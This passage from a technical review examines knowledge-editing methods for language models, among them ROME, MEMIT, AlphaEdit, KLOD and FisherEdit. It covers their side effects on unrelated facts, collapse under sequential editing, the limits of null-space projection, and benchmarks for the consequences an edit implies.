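MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, spreads its changes over several layers (six in GPT-J). Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of existing knowledge, those of $K_1$ the keys of the new facts, and those of $R$ the residuals that the edit has to supply. If the original matrix already fits the old knowledge as well as it can, MEMIT's objective for one layer comes down to minimizing

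$$\|\Delta W K_1 - R\|^2 + \|\Delta W K_0\|^2,$$

with the solution

$$\Delta W = R K_1^\top\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

The second term penalizes disturbing the preserved keys, and some later accounts omit it. *CaseEdit* (2025), for example, replaces it with $\lambda\|\Delta W\|^2$. That would penalize a change equally in every direction, whereas MEMIT's penalty is heaviest in the directions most common among ordinary keys. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one trade-off between preserving and memorizing. ROME requires the exact new value, while MEMIT allows some error in the new values as well as the old ones.

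After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the original for 98.9% of the edited facts, and its neighborhood score fell from 83.5 to 73.7. The neighborhood score is the percentage of prompts about unedited facts for which the original answer is still more probable than the new one, so a ruined model gets about 50 by chance. After 10,000 ROME edits, made one after another, GPT-J scored 50.2. On zsRE, a question-answering set where the model has to produce the answer, GPT-J got 27.0% of unrelated facts right before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT and 0.9% after ROME.

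### Editing works where the fact isn't

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing barely helps predict how well an edit will work, although ROME's success had seemed to confirm that tracing finds where a model stores a fact. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and for many of them the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. They then edited each fact at several layers. If tracing finds the stored fact and an edit replaces it, the edit should work best where the tracing effect is strongest. But at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

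This is partly a ceiling effect. At every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain. Still, ROME works about equally well at layer 1 and layer 25, so its success can hardly depend on finding the right layer. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact, but that would explain ROME's success only at the middle layers. Hase and colleagues also designed a variant of the editing task to match causal tracing as closely as possible. In that variant, the tracing effect did predict success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

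The edit may add a signal strong enough to override the old fact while leaving that fact in the weights. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 XL, which completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". When Benz and colleagues converted the activations after each layer into scores for tokens, "South" first ranked highest at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 that changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" ranked highest by layer 24. They also found that causal tracing pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20 for three sentences that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris. These are hand-picked cases in an old model, but they fit what Hase and colleagues found on a larger scale.

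An edit to one fact may change only one matrix, but nobody has shown that the fact is stored in that matrix or that other facts are stored elsewhere. Calling the edit surgical is therefore misleading. Only tests on other inputs can show how far its effects spread.

### Shared words and shared answers

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether side effects follow wording more than meaning. They wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts one after another into Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit, an editing method that projects its changes away from existing knowledge. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects. The word-sharing prompts reused an edit's sentence with another subject. For the dissimilar prompts, a language model rewrote the question to avoid the edit's wording. If the edit were "Watts Humphrey works at", the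 two prompts might be "Mike works at" and "The employer of Mike is".

| Change on unrelated prompts | Word-sharing | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable next token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original model | 0.290 | 0.242 |
| Share of probability that moved to other tokens | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| An edited answer appears among the top 100 tokens | 14.2% | 7.2% |

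(Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric relative of KL divergence. Rizwan and colleagues computed it and the share of moved probability over the 20 leading tokens of either model.)

Shared words made every measure worse and doubled how often an edited answer appeared in the top 100. The size of the gap is uncertain because the rewritten prompts may be less natural than the others, and some of them probably share words with other edits among the 2,000. Even among prompts that resembled the edit in neither subject nor wording, the model changed its leading token on about half (right-hand column). Some of these changes may affect only phrasing, but it is unlikely that all of them do.

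An edit's side effects can also depend on which words the model is about to produce. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to stop models from reciting memorized text, such as the continuation of "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a". An MLP's output is a sum $\sum_i a_i v_i$ over its neurons, where $a_i$ is how strongly neuron $i$ fires and $v_i$ is a fixed output vector. The method changes $v_i$ so that it promotes the next word of the passage less or not at all, and uses least squares to keep the edit's direct effect on all other words as small as possible. Switching the neuron off would instead remove everything it contributes. The edited neuron still fires on the same inputs as before, so the edit acts on all of them.

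Hakimi and colleagues edited OLMo-7B separately for each of 634 passages and looked for damage in two kinds of text. Same-token contexts are unrelated sentences in which the original model correctly predicted a next token that the edit may have suppressed. Random contexts are ordinary text. The comparison method, REVS, also edits output vectors but makes far more updates.

| Edit | Passages still recoverable | Same-token predictions that became wrong | KL divergence in random contexts | Largest change on three benchmarks |
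|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 vector updates | 24.5% | 19.3% | 0.0004 | 0.34 points |
| Up to 20 vector updates | 2.1% | 53.3% | 0.0023 | 0.55 points |
| REVS (about 376 updates) | 32.0% | 4.1% | 0.0001 | 0.20 points |

With 20 updates, the edited model got more than half of the same-token contexts wrong, while benchmark scores changed by only about half a point. A developer who checked only random text and benchmarks would have concluded that the edit was local. On Llama 2 7B, REVS lowered the question-answering score by 8.8 points, while the five-update edit barely lowered it, though REVS also suppressed more passages.

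### From one edit to collapse

A single edit can make a model much worse at predicting unrelated text. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL place China in Antarctica, and the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. Similar edits about Sri Lanka and Germany did not cause this damage. Earlier researchers had found that the risk arises when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt. "China" met both conditions, but "Sri Lanka" is more than one token and "Germany" was in the middle of its sentence. ROME's formula for changing the weights divides by $k^\top C^{-1}k$. When the model collapses, this denominator is about a thousand times smaller than usual, which makes the change to the weights about a thousand times too large.

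More often, the damage builds up over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports the effects of editing GPT-J one fact at a time. With both the ROME and MEMIT editing methods, the model gradually forgot earlier edits, and its neighborhood score, which measures whether facts about similar subjects stay unchanged, kept falling. Every new ROME edit succeeded until the model abruptly failed. MEMIT edits succeeded somewhat less often, but the model forgot just over a third as many earlier edits and was less easily destabilized by a single edit.

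Newer models and editing methods have the same problem. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists forgotten edits and lost general ability as the two key challenges, and considers lost ability more serious because it makes the model useless and further editing pointless. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) reports results for five pairings of model and method after 1,000 edits. In three of them, accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, fell to about the level of guessing: 27.5% for AlphaEdit on a Qwen model, 24.3% for MEMIT on a Mistral model and 21.3% for an aggressive form of LoRA on Mistral. MEMIT on Qwen kept 60.5%. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and the neighborhood scores looked unremarkable. The MEMIT runs used fewer samples than the published setting to estimate the covariance of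 existing keys, which may have weakened the protection of those keys.

Small shifts that add up could explain the gradual decline. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the collapse happens because repeated edits disrupt the strongest pieces of the model's weight matrices. These pieces come from singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into parts that each turn one input direction into one output direction with a certain strength. The study found that a model's general abilities depend closely on the strongest pieces, and that as edits gradually disrupt them, both general ability and editing efficacy decline. Its remedy, REVIVE, protects these pieces, and it preserved general abilities much better in runs of up to 20,000 edits. This supports the explanation, though restricting what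 an edit can change might help whatever the cause.

The order of edits can matter as much as their number. Hakimi and colleagues made 100 edits to one model, using five updates for each, and kept them all. Perplexity rose from 16.6 to between 18.1 and 124.2, depending only on the order of the edits. After 50 edits, the average increase had been 1.3. A developer who sees little damage after 50 edits therefore can't assume that the next 50 will do as little.

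### Penalizing changes to the other answers

Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, blame part of the damage in fine-tuning on the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a higher probability for the new answer, without limit, and is indifferent to what happens among all the other tokens. KLOD stops pushing once the new answer is probable enough, and it penalizes any reshuffling of the rest. For a target token with probability $p$, the objective is

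$$\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) + 0.6\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_0\,\|\,q) + 1.2\,L_{\text{prefix}}.$$

The first term is zero once $p$ reaches the threshold $\alpha$, normally 0.85. The distribution $q$ covers every token except the target and is rescaled to sum to one, and $q_0$ is the same distribution in the original model. $L_{\text{prefix}}$ is the average KL divergence at the earlier positions of the edit's text.

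Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to Humphrey's employer: 60% to the Illinois Institute of Technology, 20% to Stanford, 10% to MIT and 10% to Harvard. An edit that raises MIT to 85% leaves 15% for the other three. The penalty is zero if those three keep their ratio of 6 to 2 to 1, which gives them 10%, 3.3% and 1.7%.

Jeong and colleagues trained 3,000 CounterFact edits into one MLP matrix, in shuffled batches over several passes. They measured locality as the share of predictions on unrelated prompts that match the original model's, which is stricter than the neighborhood score.

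| Model and method | Efficacy | Generality | Locality | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unedited | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100 | 62.1 |
| ROME | 15.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unedited | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 54.8 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 16.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix | 99.6 | 55.2 | 8.1 | 50.1 |
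| KLOD | 99.6 | 68.1 | 29.5 | 50.5 |

The gain is large, and most of it comes from the penalty on non-target tokens. Without that term, locality on Llama fell from 44.8 to 9.2. This is somewhat surprising, because the penalty is computed only on the edit's own prompts, not on unrelated text. Apparently much of the damage to unrelated facts comes from changes that weren't necessary for the edit.

KLOD gains locality on Llama but loses about eight points of generality. Raising the threshold to nearly 1 increases generality to 62.4 but reduces locality to 19.5. Each edit also takes about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, though still under a second, because KLOD has to compute the original model's distributions.

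Even at the better setting, more than half of Llama's predictions on unrelated CounterFact prompts changed, as did about 70% of Qwen's. KLOD did much better on zsRE, where locality on Llama was 86.5 after 3,000 edits and still around 60 after 150,000, compared with roughly 30 for ordinary fine-tuning. The results probably differ so much because zsRE's unrelated facts are drawn at random from a large pool, while CounterFact's are close neighbors of the edited facts. Meng and colleagues had already warned that this makes zsRE insensitive to damage.

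## Do edits built to be orthogonal to other knowledge leave it alone?

A penalty such as KLOD's reduces side effects but can't rule them out. AlphaEdit is designed to rule them out by changing a weight matrix only in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. A short proof shows that such an edit doesn't affect that knowledge, but real models don't meet the proof's main condition, and AlphaEdit changes many answers that it should leave alone.

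### The method and its proof

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from MEMIT's objective. In their view, existing editors give the new facts too much weight and preserved knowledge too little. AlphaEdit drops the penalty for disturbing preserved keys and imposes a constraint instead:

1. Run Wikipedia text through the model and collect 100,000 keys as the columns of a matrix $K_0$.
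2. Compute $C = K_0K_0^\top$, which records how strongly these keys use each direction.
3. Split $C$ into perpendicular directions $u_j$ (its eigenvectors), each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, the sum of the squared components of all the keys along $u_j$.
4. Discard every direction whose eigenvalue exceeds a threshold $\tau$, here 0.01. Put the remaining directions side by side in a matrix $\hat U$ and form the projector $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$, which removes from any vector its components along the discarded directions.
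5. Allow only edits of the form $\Delta W\,P$.

Suppose the remaining eigenvalues are exactly zero. Then for each remaining direction $u$,

$$\|K_0^\top u\|^2 = u^\top K_0K_0^\top u = 0,$$

so $u$ is perpendicular to every preserved key. It follows that $PK_0 = 0$ and

$$(W + \Delta W\,P)\,K_0 = WK_0.$$

If an edit $\Delta W$ acts only on directions orthogonal to every preserved key, which make up the null space of those keys, the edited matrix returns the same value as before for each preserved key, however large $\Delta W$ is.

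Within this constraint, AlphaEdit fits the new facts while limiting the size of the update and its effect on earlier edits. If $K_1$ holds the new keys, $R$ their residuals and $K_p$ the keys of earlier edits, it minimizes

$$\|\Delta W\,P K_1 - R\|^2 + \|\Delta W\,P\|^2 + \|\Delta W\,P K_p\|^2.$$

This has an exact solution, and the developer can compute $P$ once and reuse it, so Fang and colleagues describe the projection as one extra line of code.

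The proof covers only the output of one matrix for the sampled keys and their weighted sums. It also holds only if the remaining eigenvalues are zero, which the threshold doesn't ensure. Later papers often omit these conditions. For example, *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) states that AlphaEdit "strictly preserves pre-existing knowledge".

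### A null space that is only approximate

Since ordinary keys typically span the whole space, the true null space contains only the zero vector, and the directions that AlphaEdit keeps have small eigenvalues, not zero ones. Liu, Liu and Li call the resulting change in the values of preserved keys knowledge leakage. They measured it over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing, with or without the term that protects earlier edits, and often exceeded MEMIT's. MEMIT still penalizes changes to preserved keys, while AlphaEdit drops that penalty on the assumption that the changes are zero, which probably explains the difference. (The final outputs show no clear advantage either, as AlphaEdit had a higher KL divergence than MEMIT in several comparisons by Liu, Xu and colleagues.)

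A short calculation shows what the threshold does guarantee. For any update $\Delta W$ that has already passed through the projector,

$$\|\Delta W K_0\|^2 = \sum_j \lambda_j\,\|\Delta W u_j\|^2 \le \tau\,\|\Delta W\|^2.$$

The leakage is therefore at most $\sqrt{\tau}$ times the size of the update. A small threshold gives little protection if the update is large, and projection can require a large update.

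In an invented example with two directions, let $C$ be an average over keys instead of a sum. Ordinary keys are large in the first direction and have a typical component of 0.07 in the second. The eigenvalue of the second direction is then about 0.005, below the threshold, so an edit may use only that direction. If the key to edit is $(1, 0.1)$, projection leaves only its second component, 0.1. To shift the key's value by the full residual, the update must add ten residuals per unit of that component. The value of an ordinary key then typically moves by $10 \times 0.07 = 0.7$ residuals.

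AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of the update would prevent both this and the edit itself. With the objective above, the target value would move by only 1% of the residual and the ordinary value by 0.7%. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) points out that a fact is hard to edit when little of its key lies in the permitted directions, and adapts the strength of the penalty to each edit.

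### How much the projection contributes

In most real edits, the projector removes far less than in this example. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions in an edited layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct exceeded the default threshold. The projector therefore keeps more than 99% of the directions and is almost the identity matrix, which would leave an update unchanged. Efficacy, generality and the neighborhood score barely changed at most penalty strengths when they switched the projector off and kept the penalty on the update's size.

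The penalty had a much larger effect. At a strength of $10^{-5}$, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during editing and all three scores collapsed. At $10^{-3}$ or more, the updates stayed bounded. Between $10^{-3}$ and 1, the average of the three scores varied by less than two points in each of three models.

Yang and colleagues also lowered the threshold so that the projector removed more directions. The neighborhood score rose, but efficacy and generality fell sharply. The removed directions carry part of the edited fact's key as well as other knowledge, so a developer can protect more of the other knowledge only by weakening the edit.

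Other results suggest that the projector sometimes matters more. Fang and colleagues added it to three other editors and reported average improvements of 28% in editing and 43% in general ability. *Moir* (2026) compared two sets of preserved keys, with the threshold tuned for each model. Preserving keys from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, did not protect Qwen3's grade-school mathematics or programming, and AlphaEdit reduced both scores to near zero. With the keys that *Moir* proposes, both scores stayed close to their original levels. The choice of keys made little difference for OLMo2 and Llama 3.

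### Results after thousands of edits

Fang and colleagues' own results already showed that AlphaEdit affects other facts. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, Llama 3's neighborhood score fell from 89.5 to 67.9. MEMIT did far worse, with a neighborhood score of 51.6, close to chance, and an efficacy of 65.7% compared with AlphaEdit's 98.9%. On six general language tasks, AlphaEdit preserved the original performance through 3,000 edits, while the other methods' scores were approaching zero by 2,000.

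Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code on the three original models and five others. Their results after 2,000 CounterFact edits were:

| Model | Efficacy | Neighborhood score before | Neighborhood score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 99.3 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 83.4 | 75.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 78.1 | 66.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5 | 87.1 | 66.5 |
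| Llama3.2-1B | 91.7 | 85.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.3 | 86.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 48.9 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

The published scores for the original models are reliable. Llama3-8B lost about half of its margin over the chance score of 50. Its score didn't fall on zsRE, where answers to unrelated questions are easier to preserve.

Among the newer models, the neighborhood score fell by only four points in Qwen2.5-3B but by 31 in Gemma2-2B, even though most edits to Gemma2-2B failed. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is a normalization step that Gemma 2 applies after each MLP. This step rescales the MLP's output, whereas AlphaEdit assumes that a change to this output reaches the rest of the model unaltered. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about side effects, because that model scored near chance even before editing.

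Beyond 2,000 edits, the evidence is harder to interpret. After 5,000 edits, all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested scored about 50 on efficacy, generality and neighboring facts. After 10,000, GPT-J's efficacy was back at 97.8% and Llama3-8B's had risen to 69.4%, while the other two models had not recovered. Further edits are unlikely to repair a broken model, and GPT-J's scores on general language tasks declined only gradually over this range, so a fault in the CounterFact test may explain part of the drop at 5,000.

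The decline in Llama3-8B is better supported. Its score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that models edited with AlphaEdit, MEMIT and two other editors scored close to zero on general language tasks within about 4,000 edits. The paper's method, which controls norms (the sizes of vectors or matrices), avoided such a collapse through all 20,877 edits. This again suggests that the size of the changes matters at least as much as their direction.

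The edits also changed refusals, which XSTest measures with a mix of harmful requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama3-8B had the best score of the four models and kept it until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply to the level of the others. Suresh and Hariharan report one combined score, so the drop could mean more compliance with harmful requests, more refusals of harmless ones, or both. The scores of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J changed little after the early edits, but these models had not been trained to refuse.

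The reproduction also found incoherent text in models whose efficacy and neighborhood scores matched the published ones. Those scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so they had not revealed the problem. Suresh and Hariharan traced some of the incoherence to the code that generates text for evaluation. After they replaced that code, the unedited models wrote better text, but the edited ones still wrote incoherent text. They couldn't tell whether AlphaEdit or another fault in the code was responsible.

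### Protecting earlier edits

The most effective improvement so far is history-aware editing, which treats the keys of earlier edits as knowledge to preserve. AlphaEdit already does this through the $K_p$ term, and the same idea works for MEMIT. For the edit at step $t$, with key $k_t$ and residual $r_t$, the update becomes

$$\Delta W_t = r_t k_t^\top\Big(k_tk_t^\top + \sum_{s<t} k_sk_s^\top + \lambda K_0K_0^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

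The sum over earlier keys penalizes new edits that reuse their directions. This should help earlier edits survive, and Liu, Liu and Li found that it also preserves general ability. After 2,000 single edits to Llama 3, a history-aware editor had an efficacy of 95.6% and an MMLU score of 59.8. Without the history, efficacy was zero and MMLU had fallen to 10.

Their explanation is that history-aware updates overlap less, so they add up to a smaller total change. They prove this for cases where no two updates point in opposing directions. Smaller steps alone don't give the same result. Doubling MEMIT's penalty, or protecting random keys instead of the earlier ones, also reduced the total change but worsened editing performance.

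The benefit depends heavily on which part of the prompt the edit takes its key from. CounterFact edits use the subject's name, which differs from fact to fact. When Liu, Liu and Li instead used the prompt's last token, often a common word such as "is", efficacy on Llama 3 was only 54.7% after 300 edits, even with the history, and the model had collapsed by 2,000 edits. The researchers expect similar trouble when many edits concern one subject.

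Several methods extend this protection. *EvoEdit* (2025) updates the null space as edits accumulate. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives a sequential version of AlphaEdit that gives the same weights as editing all the facts in one batch, so the order of the edits no longer matters if the keys and residuals are fixed. This removes the errors from editing sequentially but not the leakage from the batch edit itself. Liu, Liu and Li's own method, BetaEdit, restores the penalty on preserved keys that AlphaEdit dropped and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits so that it also covers earlier edits.

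After 10,000 single CounterFact edits, BetaEdit had an efficacy of 73.2% on Llama 3 and 78.5% on Qwen3, and MMLU scores remained at 57.4 and 59.2. All ten other methods, including AlphaEdit and MEMIT, had an efficacy of zero on both models. Removing either the restored penalty or the updated projector from BetaEdit also reduced efficacy to zero on these two models, though not on GPT-J.

BetaEdit prevents collapse over 10,000 edits, but by a stricter measure the models still lost more than half of the neighboring facts they had known. Liu, Liu and Li count an unrelated fact as preserved only if the right answer is still the model's most probable one. On this measure, Llama 3's score fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% after, and Qwen3's fell from 14.0% to 3.8%.

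Their results also weaken the case for AlphaEdit over MEMIT. When both methods used history-aware updates and made one edit at a time, MEMIT's efficacy on Llama 3 was 87.1% after 5,000 edits, while AlphaEdit's was zero. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit did better, with 95.9% efficacy compared with 74.5% for MEMIT.

### Penalizing changes by their effect on the output

Yang and colleagues replace the projector altogether. FisherEdit penalizes a change to each weight according to how strongly that weight affects the model's predictions. The measure is the Fisher value $F_{ij}$, which they estimate as the average squared gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the weight, using 1,000 MMLU examples. For a small update, the average KL divergence between the outputs before and after is roughly

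$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,(\Delta W_{ij})^2.$$

Unlike AlphaEdit's constraint, which concerns one layer, this penalty concerns the final output. It is still an approximation that ignores interactions between weights and holds only for small changes. It is also averaged over the examples used to estimate it.

FisherEdit, which uses a newer penalty, protected neighboring facts about as well as AlphaEdit did. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their neighborhood scores were 73.9 and 73.8, averaged over three random orderings of the edits. FisherEdit's main improvement was in generality, where it scored 92.7 against AlphaEdit's 90.2. It also avoided noticeable losses that AlphaEdit caused on programming and graduate-level science questions.

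### From one layer to the final answer

An exact null space would protect a text completely if the sample contained the keys at every token of the text, in each layer that AlphaEdit edits (five in Llama 3). The first edited layer would then produce its old output at every token. The next would receive its old inputs, compute its old keys and produce its old output, and so on up to the final probabilities. But a sample that represents everything a model should keep probably rules out any edit, as with the three keys in a plane, and a smaller sample protects less.

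This argument fails at the first edited layer if the null space is only approximate. A small shift there changes the keys in the next edited layer, but the developer computed that layer's projector from the old keys. Later layers can then amplify or dampen the shift, as they can with orthogonalized steering vectors.

Changing an update after projection can also undo the protection. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) simulated ten institutions that each made 500 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-2 XL and then merged their updates. The merging rule multiplied each update by a matrix of weights, which turned part of it back toward the protected directions. About 14% of the merged update, measured by its norm, lay outside the null space. Making all 5,000 edits in one place gave a neighborhood score of 64.4 and an edit success rate of 97.1%. Merging with this rule gave 60.2 and 79.7%. Simple averaging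 and the merging rule that Sugawara and Okada propose both keep the merged update in the null space.

In a real model, orthogonality therefore only limits the total shift in one layer's outputs across the sampled keys, and that limit loosens as the accumulated update grows. Outputs for keys unlike those in the sample can shift much further. Even a shift within the limit may change the model's answer if another answer scored almost as high.

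## Which other answers ought to change when one fact is edited?

An edit that changed one answer and no others would often make the model contradict itself. For example, if the edit to Watts Humphrey's employer changed nothing else, the model would answer that he works at MIT and commutes to Chicago. The edit should also change the city to Cambridge, Massachusetts, but leave his birthplace the same. Perfect locality in the strict sense would therefore be a fault, and a test that counts every other changed answer as damage would reward it.

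Researchers use the term "ripple effect" in conflicting ways. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the changes that an edit implies. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for unwanted changes, which Wang, Gu and colleagues want editing methods to eliminate completely. Their method finds the facts that an edit changed most and retrains the model on the original answers. After the Humphrey edit, this retraining could restore the commute to Chicago.

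### Consequences depend on background beliefs

Even Humphrey's commute should change only under certain assumptions, such as that he doesn't work from home. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that this difficulty is general, because model editing is a form of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should fit new information into its existing beliefs. In the classical theory, called AGM after its three authors, the agent keeps its beliefs consistent. When new information contradicts old beliefs, the agent gives up those with the least explanatory power and informational value. The demand for locality resembles this principle of minimal change, but AGM puts consistency first.

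Consistency alone rarely settles which beliefs to give up. Suppose a model places Humphrey at the Illinois Institute of Technology and the institute in Chicago, and an edit puts his workplace in Massachusetts. The model could change his employer or the institute's location. Changing the location would affect everyone who works there, so changing as few beliefs as possible favors a new employer, but it doesn't determine which one. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and no theory for choosing among such possibilities is generally accepted. The benchmark *RippleBench* (2025) plots changes in a model's knowledge against semantic distance from the target, but it doesn't address this choice because it doesn't specify what a good curve looks like.

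ROME and MEMIT minimize the disturbance to stored values. Their objectives have no term for consistency, so an edit can minimize that disturbance and still leave the model with contradictory answers.

For consequences that are only probable, Hase and colleagues take Bayesian reasoning as the standard. If $u$ ranges over Humphrey's possible employers and $c$ is a city he might commute to, then

$$p(c) = \sum_u p(c\mid u)\,p(u).$$

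Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of MIT's staff and 2% of the Illinois institute's staff commute to Cambridge, and that Humphrey must work at one of the two. If the edit raises the model's probability that he works at MIT from 5% to 95%, its probability that he commutes to Cambridge should rise from 6.4% to 85.6%. Whether its answer about his birthplace should change depends on why the edit was made. If he has changed jobs, that answer should stay the same. If the edit corrects an old mistake and the model was unsure where he was born, Massachusetts becomes slightly more likely, because people often work near where they grew up.

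To get exact targets, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In this world some facts make others likely, as a person's place of education does their occupation. They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens about this world, fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, and edited the transformer with a small LoRA update. For edits that should change a second answer about the same person or thing, agreement with the Bayesian model's answers was:

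| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The fact that should change with it | 97% | 1% |
| Another subject, same relation | 91% | 90% |
| Another subject, different relation | 98% | 98% |

These edits would score nearly perfectly on a conventional test of efficacy and of locality on other subjects. The transformer is tiny, and Hase and colleagues allow that a larger one might do better. They also question whether language models have beliefs to revise. If a model works more like a database, keeping it consistent is the developer's job.

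### Testing for consequences

Cohen and colleagues restricted their benchmark, RippleEdits, to consequences within two steps of the edited fact. One of their examples adds a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, to the musician Prince. Four of the six criteria test for changes that should happen, and two for changes that should not:

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
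|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes, Prince is one |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes, it now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes, because Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes, this is Prince's full name |
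| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | No, Tyka Nelson still is |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The last row shows how hard it is to decide which other answers should change. One of the rules that Cohen and colleagues describe for generating tests assigns a person their sibling's mother. By that rule, Prince's mother should change after the edit. But it would be just as consistent for Carminowe's mother to change instead, or for the two to be half-brothers with different mothers.

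The benchmark covers 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, all from Wikidata. Cohen and colleagues wrote sentence templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations, then generated about 19 to 27 questions per edit. They scored only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model already knew.

The average scores of the three weight editors tested, including ROME and MEMIT, ranged from 38 to 66 across models. Aliasing raised these averages, since every score on it was at least 86.8. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored about 38 on both kinds of composition and on relation specificity, and 26.5 on logical generalization. Scores on logical generalization were much lower when the edited fact was about a popular subject, which has more facts connected to it. ROME's score on GPT-J was 53.8 for random facts and 5.5 for popular ones.

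In most failures, the edit had disturbed related knowledge without updating it. Among 200 questions that LLaMA failed after ROME edits, it gave a non-answer such as "unknown" to 45%, a wrong or irrelevant answer to 34.5%, and the old answer to 20.5%.

*MQuAKE* (2023) tested longer chains, of up to four facts. If an edit makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, the model's answer about the citizenship of the book's author should change from American to British. After editing with any method except fine-tuning, GPT-J recalled real-world updates almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the chained questions fell well below the unedited model's. Accuracy improved substantially when the model wrote out its reasoning, and dropped when more edits were made at once. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists accuracies of 18.1% for ROME and 12.3% for MEMIT on *MQuAKE*'s counterfactual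 questions.

### Facts a model can state but not use

These benchmarks date from 2023, but the problem persists. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify three reasons why ROME edits fail on chained questions. An edit in a late layer can take effect too late for the model to use it in the next step of the chain, late edits generalize poorly, and the model tends to give the edited answer even to questions about something else. Redundant edits raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, nearly doubling it, but somewhat reduced locality and fluency.

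*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) traces the failure of fine-tuning to the form in which it stores a fact. For example, after an edit changes a woman's citizenship to Japanese, the model might be asked, "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen ..." The model has to represent "the country she is a citizen of" as Japan in its middle layers, because later steps use that representation to look up the head of state. Fine-tuning teaches the model to output the word "Japan" but leaves the representation about as far from Japan as before.

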